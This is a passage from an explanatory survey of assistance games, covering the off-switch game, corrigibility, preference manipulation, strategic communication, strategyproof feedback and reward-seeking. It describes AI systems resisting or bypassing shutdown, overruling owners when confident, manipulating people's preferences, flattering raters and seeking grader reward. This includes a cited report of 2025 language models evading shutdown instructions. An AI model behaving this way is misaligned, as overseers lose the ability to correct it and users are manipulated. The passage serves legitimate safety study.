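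The better plan depends on which of her tastes counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules for deciding this and illustrate the rules' weaknesses with two characters. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if they convinced him, he would want to see them all the time. Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Its cost |
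|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | If it plans at least three steps ahead, the robot turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The robot has even more freedom to manipulate Bob, and one step is enough |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Derek becomes a poet and stays one, unhappily; if Bob starts out convinced, he stays convinced |
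| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the robot | The robot gives up on helping people improve their values, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the robot may not affect how their wants develop | The robot often does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The robot is less capable, and may offer clickbait that the person later regrets |
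| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may still turn the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as having no robot | Often the only acceptable plan is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing methods resemble rules in this table, though nobody chose those rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to final reward, so flattery or hiding information can increase the chatbot's reward if it wins the rater over.

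Limiting how far ahead the robot plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the kitchen, the coffee habit is worthwhile for the robot only if it plans more than 14 days ahead, so a shorter limit would protect the owner. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for real-time reward, in games with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average rating could be higher after the change than it could be without the change, a robot that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. But with clickbait, a short limit does harm, because a robot that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

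ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious attempt to allow helpful influence. If the owner would otherwise have made her own tea, the robot can make it for her, because she would be glad to save the effort whichever drink she preferred. But the rule doesn't help with Bob, because one version of him objects to any conspiracy theories and the other objects to having none. Carroll and colleagues' deliberately tiny examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

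Better information about her tastes would not settle which rule to use. Carroll and colleagues assume that the robot already knows every reward function the person could have and how its actions would change which one the person has, yet the disagreement remains. They also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. For example, Bob's numbers would also fit someone who dreads a course of therapy and is glad of it afterwards.

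The robot would have to ask which changes she would welcome, rather than what she wants to drink. The model can't directly represent her answer, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can judge changes in their own preferences. The timing of the question would still matter. If the robot asks after a week of coffee, she answers with preferences it has already changed. Asking beforehand keeps the robot from changing her preferences to get her consent, but she may refuse a change she would later have been glad of.

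## Does a robot that shares the human's reward accept correction?

A robot can also ask for permission, as in "May I throw out this old tin of tea?" This is a query like any other, except that one possible answer is "stop". Researchers call a robot *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition by Soares and colleagues, in which the robot does so "despite default incentives for rational agents to resist". A robot whose fixed goal is to fetch coffee has such an incentive. It can't fetch coffee while it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

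A robot in an assistance game has a reason not to disable its off switch, because a human who reaches for it probably knows something about the reward that the robot doesn't.

### Permission as a query

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this reasoning to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

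- *act* without asking, disabling the switch if necessary, which earns $U$;
- *switch itself off*, which earns 0;
- *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting. She then either lets the robot go ahead, which earns $U$, or switches it off, which earns 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring earns whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. That is at least as much as acting earns and at least as much as switching off earns, whatever $U$ turns out to be. The same must therefore hold on average:

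$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

If the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the owner wants the shelf space, which makes throwing out the tin worth 1, and a 0.3 probability that she is fond of the tin, which makes throwing it out worth −1. Acting without deferring to her earns 0.4 on average. Deferring earns 0.7 if she never makes mistakes, because she stops the robot when she is fond of the tin. The difference of 0.3 is the value of information from her answer.

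The argument requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If lightning might switch the robot off, waiting to see whether it strikes earns only some fraction of $U$, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that treats its owner as another random hazard has no reason to wait for her either.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring earns $0.7(1-e) - 0.3e = 0.7 - e$. The robot should defer only if this exceeds 0.4, which means $e$ must be below 0.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the threshold is the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that was 95% sure the tin should go would defer only to an owner who erred less than 5% of the time.

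A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect human, and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider not deferring the right behaviour in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is fairly certain what it should do, and showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $f(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

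$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f'(U)\big] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her approval depends strongly on the reward. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. With a perfect human and $\mu = 1$, deferring adds 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.76 when it is 3.

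Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, so that it accepts correction, makes it less useful because it also gets worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that too little uncertainty is the more common problem with standard machine learning. They simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons before it decided whether to defer. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the reward, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Robots that kept even a rough approximation of the correct belief sometimes deferred, and their decisions were close to those of a robot with a much more accurate approximation.

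### Deferring is more than listening

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can end deference. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value of the booking to Alice between −10 and 90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking earns 40 on average, and deferring earns 40.5 if Alice never makes a mistake. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, deferring earns $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob should stop deferring once her error rate passes about 1.2%.

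This is consistent with the rule that information never has negative value, because a robot that defers has given up the option of ignoring the answer. If Alice errs 2% of the time, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said, so listening to her and then deciding is worth 40, while doing what she says is worth 39.7.

The difference is clearest for a human who always chooses the worse option. According to Benavoli and colleagues, this is how Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues modelled irrationality in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). Deferring to such an owner about the tin would earn −0.3, while a robot that knew her habit could do the opposite of what she said and earn 0.7.

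Neth accepts that Rob is right to book the hotel if Rob's prior is sensible, since a "no" from Alice is fairly likely to be a mistake. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when a robot's designers could not write down the right reward, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth borrows an example with higher stakes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough in this plan may carry it out without asking.

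The hotel threshold is low partly because, when Alice dislikes the hotel, she dislikes it by only 5 on average. If the bad outcomes averaged −200, with the same probability, Rob should defer even if she erred almost a third of the time. So a robot that recognises how bad an action could be will defer even to a human who errs often. The orange sky is dangerous because the robot might not recognise it as bad.

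Neth also questions whether a robot would always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the robot maximises expected reward and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Designers could avoid building such cautious robots, but Neth points out that many people are cautious themselves and may want a robot that respects this. Real robots will also have to approximate Bayesian updating, because doing it exactly is NP-hard, and a robot that might misinterpret an answer can have good reason not to ask.

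### More than one decision

The off-switch game ends after one action, so a robot loses no later opportunities by switching off. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) In its example, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1, but doesn't know which is which. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. It correctly infers that this action is bad, but stays on to ask about the other one.

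A third answer, "wait", fixes this by letting the human reject the proposal without ending the game. She can now say "wait" if another action might be worthwhile. If she is rational and says "switch off" instead, the robot can infer that nothing it could do would help, so it has no reason to stay on.

The repair works less well for people who make mistakes. Freedman and Gleave argue that a plan covering many rounds is much harder to judge than one action, so people should make more errors as plans get longer. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but the questions would take up much more of the owner's time. If the owner errs 10% of the time, asking about the tin is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.2.

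A robot can skip a question and still accept correction. For example, it can rinse a plate without permission but stop when its owner tells it to. In the original game, however, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot was hard to correct in a milder sense, because no single human move could steer it to the squat shape.

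### After the robot has learned everything it can

The robot defers to its owner because she knows something it doesn't, but it can also learn this by watching her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once the robot has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible, as if that average were a fixed goal. A robot that expects to reach this point may also resist being switched off earlier, so that it can use what it will learn.

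Suppose the robot's owner errs 5% of the time and, after long observation, the robot is 99% sure that the tin should go. By the robot's own estimate, acting earns 0.98 and deferring earns 0.94. If its owner says "stop", the robot calculates an 84% chance that she is mistaken.

A robot that believes its owner's behaviour reveals little about what she wants has no reason to defer when she says "stop", because saying "stop" is also behaviour. Designers therefore can't make a robot accept correction by giving it this belief.

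Rohin Shah replies that the loss of deference is harmful only if the robot's belief is wrong. A robot that has learned what people want will know, for example, that they don't want to die, so no one will need to stop it from killing them. In the tin example, the robot will be right to overrule its owner 84% of the time if its belief and its model of her are accurate. Gleave agrees, in a comment on the post with Freedman, that the loss of deference may be acceptable if the robot has learned her preferences perfectly.

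Whether the robot accepts correction depends on whether the true reward was among the possibilities it started with. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they like, but no reason to listen when they object to the paperclips, because under every reward it considers possible, they want paperclips.

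### An error in the reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a game in which one programming error has this effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of robots, a programmer has flipped a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

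A faulty robot prefers the risky action under either value of $\theta$, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which reduces the average reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Carey then added an off switch that the human can use after the robot has started the risky action, and tried several ways of getting the robot to respect it.

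| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the human earn a positive average reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but the robot can go around the switch | Goes around it | No |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the fault | No, 0 |
| Shutting down earns what continuing would have earned; going around the switch has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes |
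| The same, but going around the switch brings a small gain | Goes around it | No |

The last two designs use *utility indifference*, which is meant to leave the robot with no preference about whether anyone presses the switch. Carey's examples show that this is fragile, because a robot would have enough reason to take the switch apart if it could reuse the parts for something slightly useful.

Checking the robot's model against human behaviour doesn't catch every error. In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicted the human's orders badly. Carey describes a robot that passes this test even though its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts perfectly that the human will order that action, but after the trial it always performs the bad one.

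Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that the inventors of assistance games never thought the framework guaranteed corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. But an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it is much less useful if it works only when the prior, the reward model and the list of actions are all correct. Giving every conceivable reward some probability would remove many of these errors in principle, but Carey argues that reasoning over so many rewards is intractable, and that the shortcuts designers would need could introduce new errors.

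### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption but kept her perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

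| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to let it run the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She still says yes only on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. When the assistant asks, she now knows that the code is new.

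Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks permission if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of decisions, which in this case involves fewer questions. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

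An assistant that can tell her everything it has seen never needs to bypass her. In the file example, it could say which code it has and let her decide, which would raise the average to 2. But more limited communication may not be enough. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message changes the best assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

In all these games, the assistant bypasses the human because this earns more of *her* reward. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the reward in a model may leave out part of what she cares about, such as having a say. They leave open how often such games occur in practice.

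### Ranking shutdown above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose changing the kind of preferences that the robot works with, partly to account for options that a person can't rank. Suppose the owner likes tea for its taste and coffee because it wakes her up, and neither reason outweighs the other. If the robot insists on an answer, she may say "tea" one morning and "coffee" the next. A robot that assumes she has a single reward function will interpret this as error, and the more error-prone she seems, the less reason it has to defer to her.

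The remedy is to let her answer "I can't choose" and to model her with separate reward functions for taste and alertness. Her preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good. The drawback is that the robot may have no best action. If no drink is best in both respects, it has to ask her, choose arbitrarily, or use a further rule supplied by its designers.

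The other change concerns the shutdown switch. Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that an agent that meets a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button, to keep people from pressing it or to get them to press it, even when it has to give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues trace the difficulty to adding up rewards. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 and the unfinished task is worth 101, a robot that maximises the sum will disobey. A larger bonus for obedience only raises how much the task must be worth before the robot disobeys.

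Another proposal is for the robot to compare plans on obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. Such a ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where no later letter can make up for an earlier one. It is also *non-Archimedean*, because no number of cups of tea adds up to one act of obedience. Shutting down ranks first if the owner says "shut down", and staying on ranks first if she says "stay on". The robot therefore gets no bonus for switching itself off when nobody has asked it to.

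A robot that ranks obeying shutdown orders above its task can't trade one off against the other. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shutdown order while the kettle is boiling, and half that chance if it stands silently by the switch. If it ranks plans by their probability of obedience, it will stand by the switch and never make tea. Designers could have it ignore very small probabilities, but they would have to decide how small. The top-ranked goal must also rule out trying to stop the owner from giving the order. Otherwise, distracting her would count as just as obedient as shutting down when told, and the robot would distract her so that it could finish the task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would find it hard to learn this ranking from data about people's preferences, so the designers would probably have to impose it.

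### Obedience as a rule

A simpler alternative is a rule that the robot stops when told to, whatever it believes about the reward. If the robot's beliefs and its model of the human are right, this rule can only reduce the reward, so it is useful only when they are wrong. In the earlier example, the robot is 99% sure the tin should go and its owner errs 5% of the time, but the true probability that the tin should go might be only 40%.

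| | The robot's 99% is right | The true figure is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts on its own estimate | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| The robot obeys its owner | 0.94 | 0.35 |

Obedience loses 0.04 if the robot is right and gains 0.55 if the robot is wrong. A designer who thinks the robot has more than about a 7% chance of being wrong should choose the rule. The robot can't reliably make this calculation for itself, because a fault like Carey's sign error would also distort its estimate of its own reliability.

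The rule has to specify whose orders count, or the car will stop whenever the toddler tells it to. Stating the rule in words may also not be enough to make a system follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown instruction so they could finish a task. For most of the models, an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in a user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

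*Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, as Robert Wilbin summarises it in notes to a podcast episode, proposes training an AI only to obey the people in charge, act cautiously and report problems. It argues that any other goal, even curing cancer, gives the AI a reason to resist correction. A robot in an assistance game has such a goal, which is to maximise the human's reward.

Carey prefers to keep the assistance game and add a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The robot would still use its beliefs to decide what to do and when to ask, but the module could override it. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module, and no incentive to remove or ignore it, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions were wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a robot within the assistance-game framework, but does not construct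 one.

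## What happens when the human and the robot do not want the same thing?

Carey's robot with the flipped sign was trying to maximize the human's reward, but it did harm because its estimate of that reward was wrong. A robot could also estimate her reward perfectly and pursue something else. Suppose the owner wants tea, but a coffee company has paid the robot's maker to have it serve coffee. A robot that mistakenly believes she wants coffee might serve her the same drink, but it would switch to tea if someone corrected its estimate, while the robot made to serve coffee would not.

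The assistance game assumes that the human and the robot share a reward, and only the bribed robot breaks that assumption. A robot that is merely mistaken still shares its owner's reward, so she has every reason to inform it. But if their payoffs differ, each may do better by misleading the other.

### What disagreement does to answers

The standard model of this problem comes from economics. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message affects them only through that action.

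In the kitchen, let $m$ be the amount of coffee that would just wake the owner up this morning, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Only she knows $m$, which depends on how tired she is. The robot does best by serving exactly $m$, but she would like $m+b$, where $b>0$. If the robot serves $y$, it loses $(y-m)^2$ and she loses $(y-m-b)^2$.

If $b=0$, she can report $m$, the robot can serve it, and neither could do better. At $b=0.1$, she would ask for 0.1 more than $m$ if the robot took her report literally. A robot that expected this would subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and so on, which means that no way of interpreting exact amounts is stable.

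A vaguer message can be stable. Suppose she says only "a little" or "a lot", and switches from one to the other at a threshold $a$. The robot's best response is to serve the middle of each range, which is $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. When $m$ is exactly $a$, she must be indifferent between the two servings, or she would want to move the threshold. The amount she wants at that point, $a+b$, must therefore lie halfway between them:

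$$a+b=\frac12\left(\frac a2+\frac{1+a}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad a=\frac12-2b.$$

At $b=0.1$ the threshold is 0.3 and the servings are 0.15 and 0.65. At the threshold she wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from each serving. At $b=0.25$ the threshold falls to 0, so she would always say "a lot", and the robot would learn nothing and serve 0.5 every day.

With more than two messages, the same condition applies at every threshold, so each range is $4b$ wider than the one below it. This means $n$ ranges fit only if $2bn(n-1)<1$, which allows at most seven messages at $b=0.01$ and two at $b=0.1$. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender always reveals only which range the hidden value is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself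 was correct.

The average losses at $b=0.1$ are:

| | Robot's loss | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She reports $m$ exactly and the robot serves it | 0 | 0.010 |
| She says "a little" or "a lot" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| She says nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

She loses about four times as much as she would if she could commit to telling the truth. She can't, because on any given morning she would gain by asking for a bit extra.

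Asking her again doesn't help, since she has the same reason to give the same answer. A better model of her wouldn't help either, because the robot's model in this example is already perfect.

### Several people, one robot

Interests can also differ when the designers have done nothing wrong. A robot that brews one pot of coffee for the owner and her flatmate can't share a reward with both of them if their tastes differ. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a game for this case. Each human tries to maximise a private reward, while the robot maximises a combination of all the humans' rewards, usually their sum.

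Suppose the robot asks the owner and her flatmate how strong the coffee should be, from 0 to 10, and brews the average. The owner wants 6 and the flatmate wants 4. If the flatmate answers honestly, the owner can ask for 8 and get 6. The flatmate's best reply is to ask for 0, and the owner then raises her request to 10. The coffee comes out at 5, which happens to be a fair compromise. But if the owner really wanted 9, the fair compromise would be 6.5, and they would still ask for 10 and 0 and get 5.

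The same arithmetic works against a common way of learning from demonstrations. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, consider a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and fits a single reward to them. The fitted reward leads the robot to behave so that its features match, on average, the mean features of the demonstrations. If there are $N$ people and one of them wants the robot's features to be $\phi^*$, her best demonstration has features as close as possible to

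$$N\phi^*-\sum_{j\neq i}\phi_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ are the features of the other people's demonstrations. For the coffee this is $2\times 6-4=8$. A computer can find such a demonstration in polynomial time, so nobody can count on manipulation being too hard to work out.

Whether a person benefits from giving a misleading demonstration depends on what the other person values. In a grid-world test in the earlier paper, a person who valued two of three features did best with an honest demonstration when the other person valued one of the same two, but did better with a misleading path when the other person valued only the third.

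Fickinger and colleagues see the same behaviour in the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. In less than a day, pranksters got it to make racist comments. They knew they were training a system, and they fed it extreme examples to shift its behaviour towards what amused them.

A cleverer rule for combining requests can't remove the problem in general. Suppose five flatmates vote on one drink for the pot, and two choose tea and two choose coffee. The fifth likes cocoa best and tea second, and does better by voting for tea. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that with three or more possible outcomes, every deterministic rule sometimes rewards this kind of tactical voting, unless it lets one fixed person decide. With only two outcomes, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result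 to rules that involve chance. The only ones that never reward tactical voting are lotteries over rules that choose between two fixed outcomes and rules that leave the choice to one person. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to robots by treating demonstrations as votes and the robot's possible trajectories as outcomes.

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people might rank the outcomes in any order. Coffee strength is easier, because everyone prefers a strength closer to their favourite. If three people want 4, 5 and 9, the robot can brew the median, 5. The person who wants 9 gains nothing by asking for 10, and the one who wants 4 gains nothing by asking for 0.

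The theorem also assumes that votes affect people's rewards only through the outcome. The second paper doesn't make this assumption. In it, a game is *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward from their own demonstrations. Suppose rewards are whole numbers, the robot's behaviour can be worth at most $M$ to anyone, and people weight the reward from their own demonstration by $\beta$. Someone who gives a misleading demonstration then loses at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$, so misleading the robot never increases their total reward if $\beta>M$.

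Even a smaller weight on the reward people get from their own actions can reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on tea, coffee or cocoa, with a random draw to break ties. One of them values the drinks at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and expects the others to vote for coffee and cocoa. An honest vote for tea leads to a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for coffee makes coffee win and is worth 0.40. Now suppose everyone must first drink a cup of whatever they vote for. The vote for tea is then worth 0.83 in total and the vote for coffee 0.80, so she votes for tea. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a voter could gain by lying for a third of all possible preferences when only the group's choice matters, but for only a ninth when the drink she votes for matters just as much.

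Even when people choose honestly, the robot may learn too little from their choices. Suppose two people value tea at 0.51 and coffee at 0.49, while a third values coffee at 1 and tea at 0. A robot that knows only their favourites will make tea, for a total value of 1.02, although coffee would give 1.98. In the earlier paper, a robot that watches one perfectly rational person and then commits to that person's favourite loses nothing. With several people, for some preferences, its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed remedy has the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which leads people to choose options in order of preference and reveal their full rankings.

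### The price of truthful feedback

Companies that train chatbots face this problem on a larger scale because they pool comparisons from many raters. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

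In the simplest example, one rater cares only about the first of two features, which we can call brevity, and another only about the second, detail. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total score of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes brevity, her reported value for A drops to 0 and B wins by 3/4 to 1/2. Her actual reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

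Raters compare answers and never state such weights, but under the Boltzmann formula they can still overstate a mild preference by choosing the same way every time. The damage can be almost total when an answer is slightly better for one rater and useless to the rest, because she can get it chosen by claiming to love another feature of it that nobody, including her, cares about.

Ruling out such lies can reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method may achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total reward, however much data it has. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies Gibbard's theorem. For example, suppose each of ten people values a different rare tea at 1, the others' rare teas at almost nothing, and ordinary tea at 0.99. Choosing ordinary tea for everyone gives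 a total of 9.9. If one person decides, they will pick their own rare tea, for a total of about 1, even if that person is chosen by lot. A rule that chooses between two fixed teas does no better when everyone dislikes both.

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose avoids this worst case by making stronger assumptions, mainly that the system can set every feature independently of the others. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about whatever remains uncertain. Because the features are independent, the best policy pushes each one as high or as low as it will go, depending on the sign of its median weight. When that median is negative, a rater who wants more of the feature can move the median only by asking for less of it, so lying never helps if the estimates are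 exact. With $n$ comparisons per rater, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

The assumption excludes the brevity-and-detail example, where more of one feature means less of the other. The method's guarantee on total reward also depends on the median approaching the average as raters are added, which doesn't happen in a lopsided population. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1. The method will then minimise a feature that people, taken together, want more of.

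*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes what all strategyproof methods have in common. Each person in effect gets a menu that depends only on what the others report, and the method gives them their favourite item on it. With the median coffee, if the other two ask for strengths 4 and 9, the third person's menu is every strength from 4 to 9. Lying can't add anything to the menu, and it may get the person a worse item from it. But explicitly listing all such methods for people who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem.

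Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two familiar methods qualify when each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. One is to choose a random person and follow that person's preferences, which a single trained model can imitate on average. The other is to hold a separate vote on each pair of answers the system will have to choose between. Each vote has only two outcomes and counts only which answer a person prefers, so people gain nothing by overstating a preference. But a majority with a weak preference can outvote a minority with a strong one.

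### When the informed player is an opponent

People who share a robot still have some interests in common, but *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The main application is network security. An attacker knows what it is after, perhaps payment details or a computer that controls machinery, and a defender has to work this out while protecting the network. The game has the same elements as an assistance game, except that the attacker receives $R(s,a,d,s';\theta)$ and the defender receives its negative. Only the attacker knows $\theta$.

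A human in an assistance game may act oddly to reveal her goal, whereas an attacker may do so to hide its goal. Suppose an intruder wants the data on one of two computers, each equally likely to be the target, and a robot can protect one of them per night for two nights. The intruder tries one computer each night and gains 1 whenever it tries its target while that computer is unprotected. The robot picks a computer at random on the first night, sees which one the intruder tries, and can use that information on the second night.

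| Intruder's first attempt | Robot always protects the computer the intruder tried | Robot protects that computer with probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The other computer | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The figures are the intruder's expected gains over both nights. A robot that takes behaviour at face value, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, can lose 1.00 to a feint. The more sceptical robot never loses more than 0.75, and no strategy can guarantee it a smaller loss.

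The example also shows that the robot now has to remember more than its belief. The intruder's safest plan is to choose its first computer at random. Bayes' rule then leaves the robot's belief at 50–50, so the two computers seem equally worth protecting. But the robot still has to remember which computer the intruder tried, because a different intruder could exploit the robot if it protected that computer with any probability other than 3/4.

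When a defender faces an attacker, an imaginary coordinator can't give both players their policies in advance, as it can in an assistance game, because the attacker would abandon any policy the defender knew about if it could gain by doing so. Zhang and colleagues therefore can't reduce the game to a single-agent problem. They solve it round by round instead, using the fact that the attacker knows everything the defender knows. In place of a belief, their defender tracks the current state and one number for each possible goal, numbers that need not be probabilities. In simulated attacks on a network, the resulting strategies outperformed those from earlier multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning methods.

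The roles reverse if the robot has acquired an objective of its own. The robot is then the informed player, and the people overseeing it have to infer its objective from behaviour it may have reason to disguise.

### What training may produce instead

Designers of a real system choose a training signal, not a payoff, and the trained network may pursue something that merely coincided with that signal. In one example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned instead to run to the right, where the coin was during training.

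A network might learn to pursue the training signal itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to please the developers.

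To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos and articles describing, for instance, a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy used the quotation marks that the grader in its own documents preferred, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the leaders'. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

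The two preferences must conflict, because when the documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else would agree. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. The method generally identified the right party, although the user-pleasing model seemed to slightly favour the grader on three of four tests.

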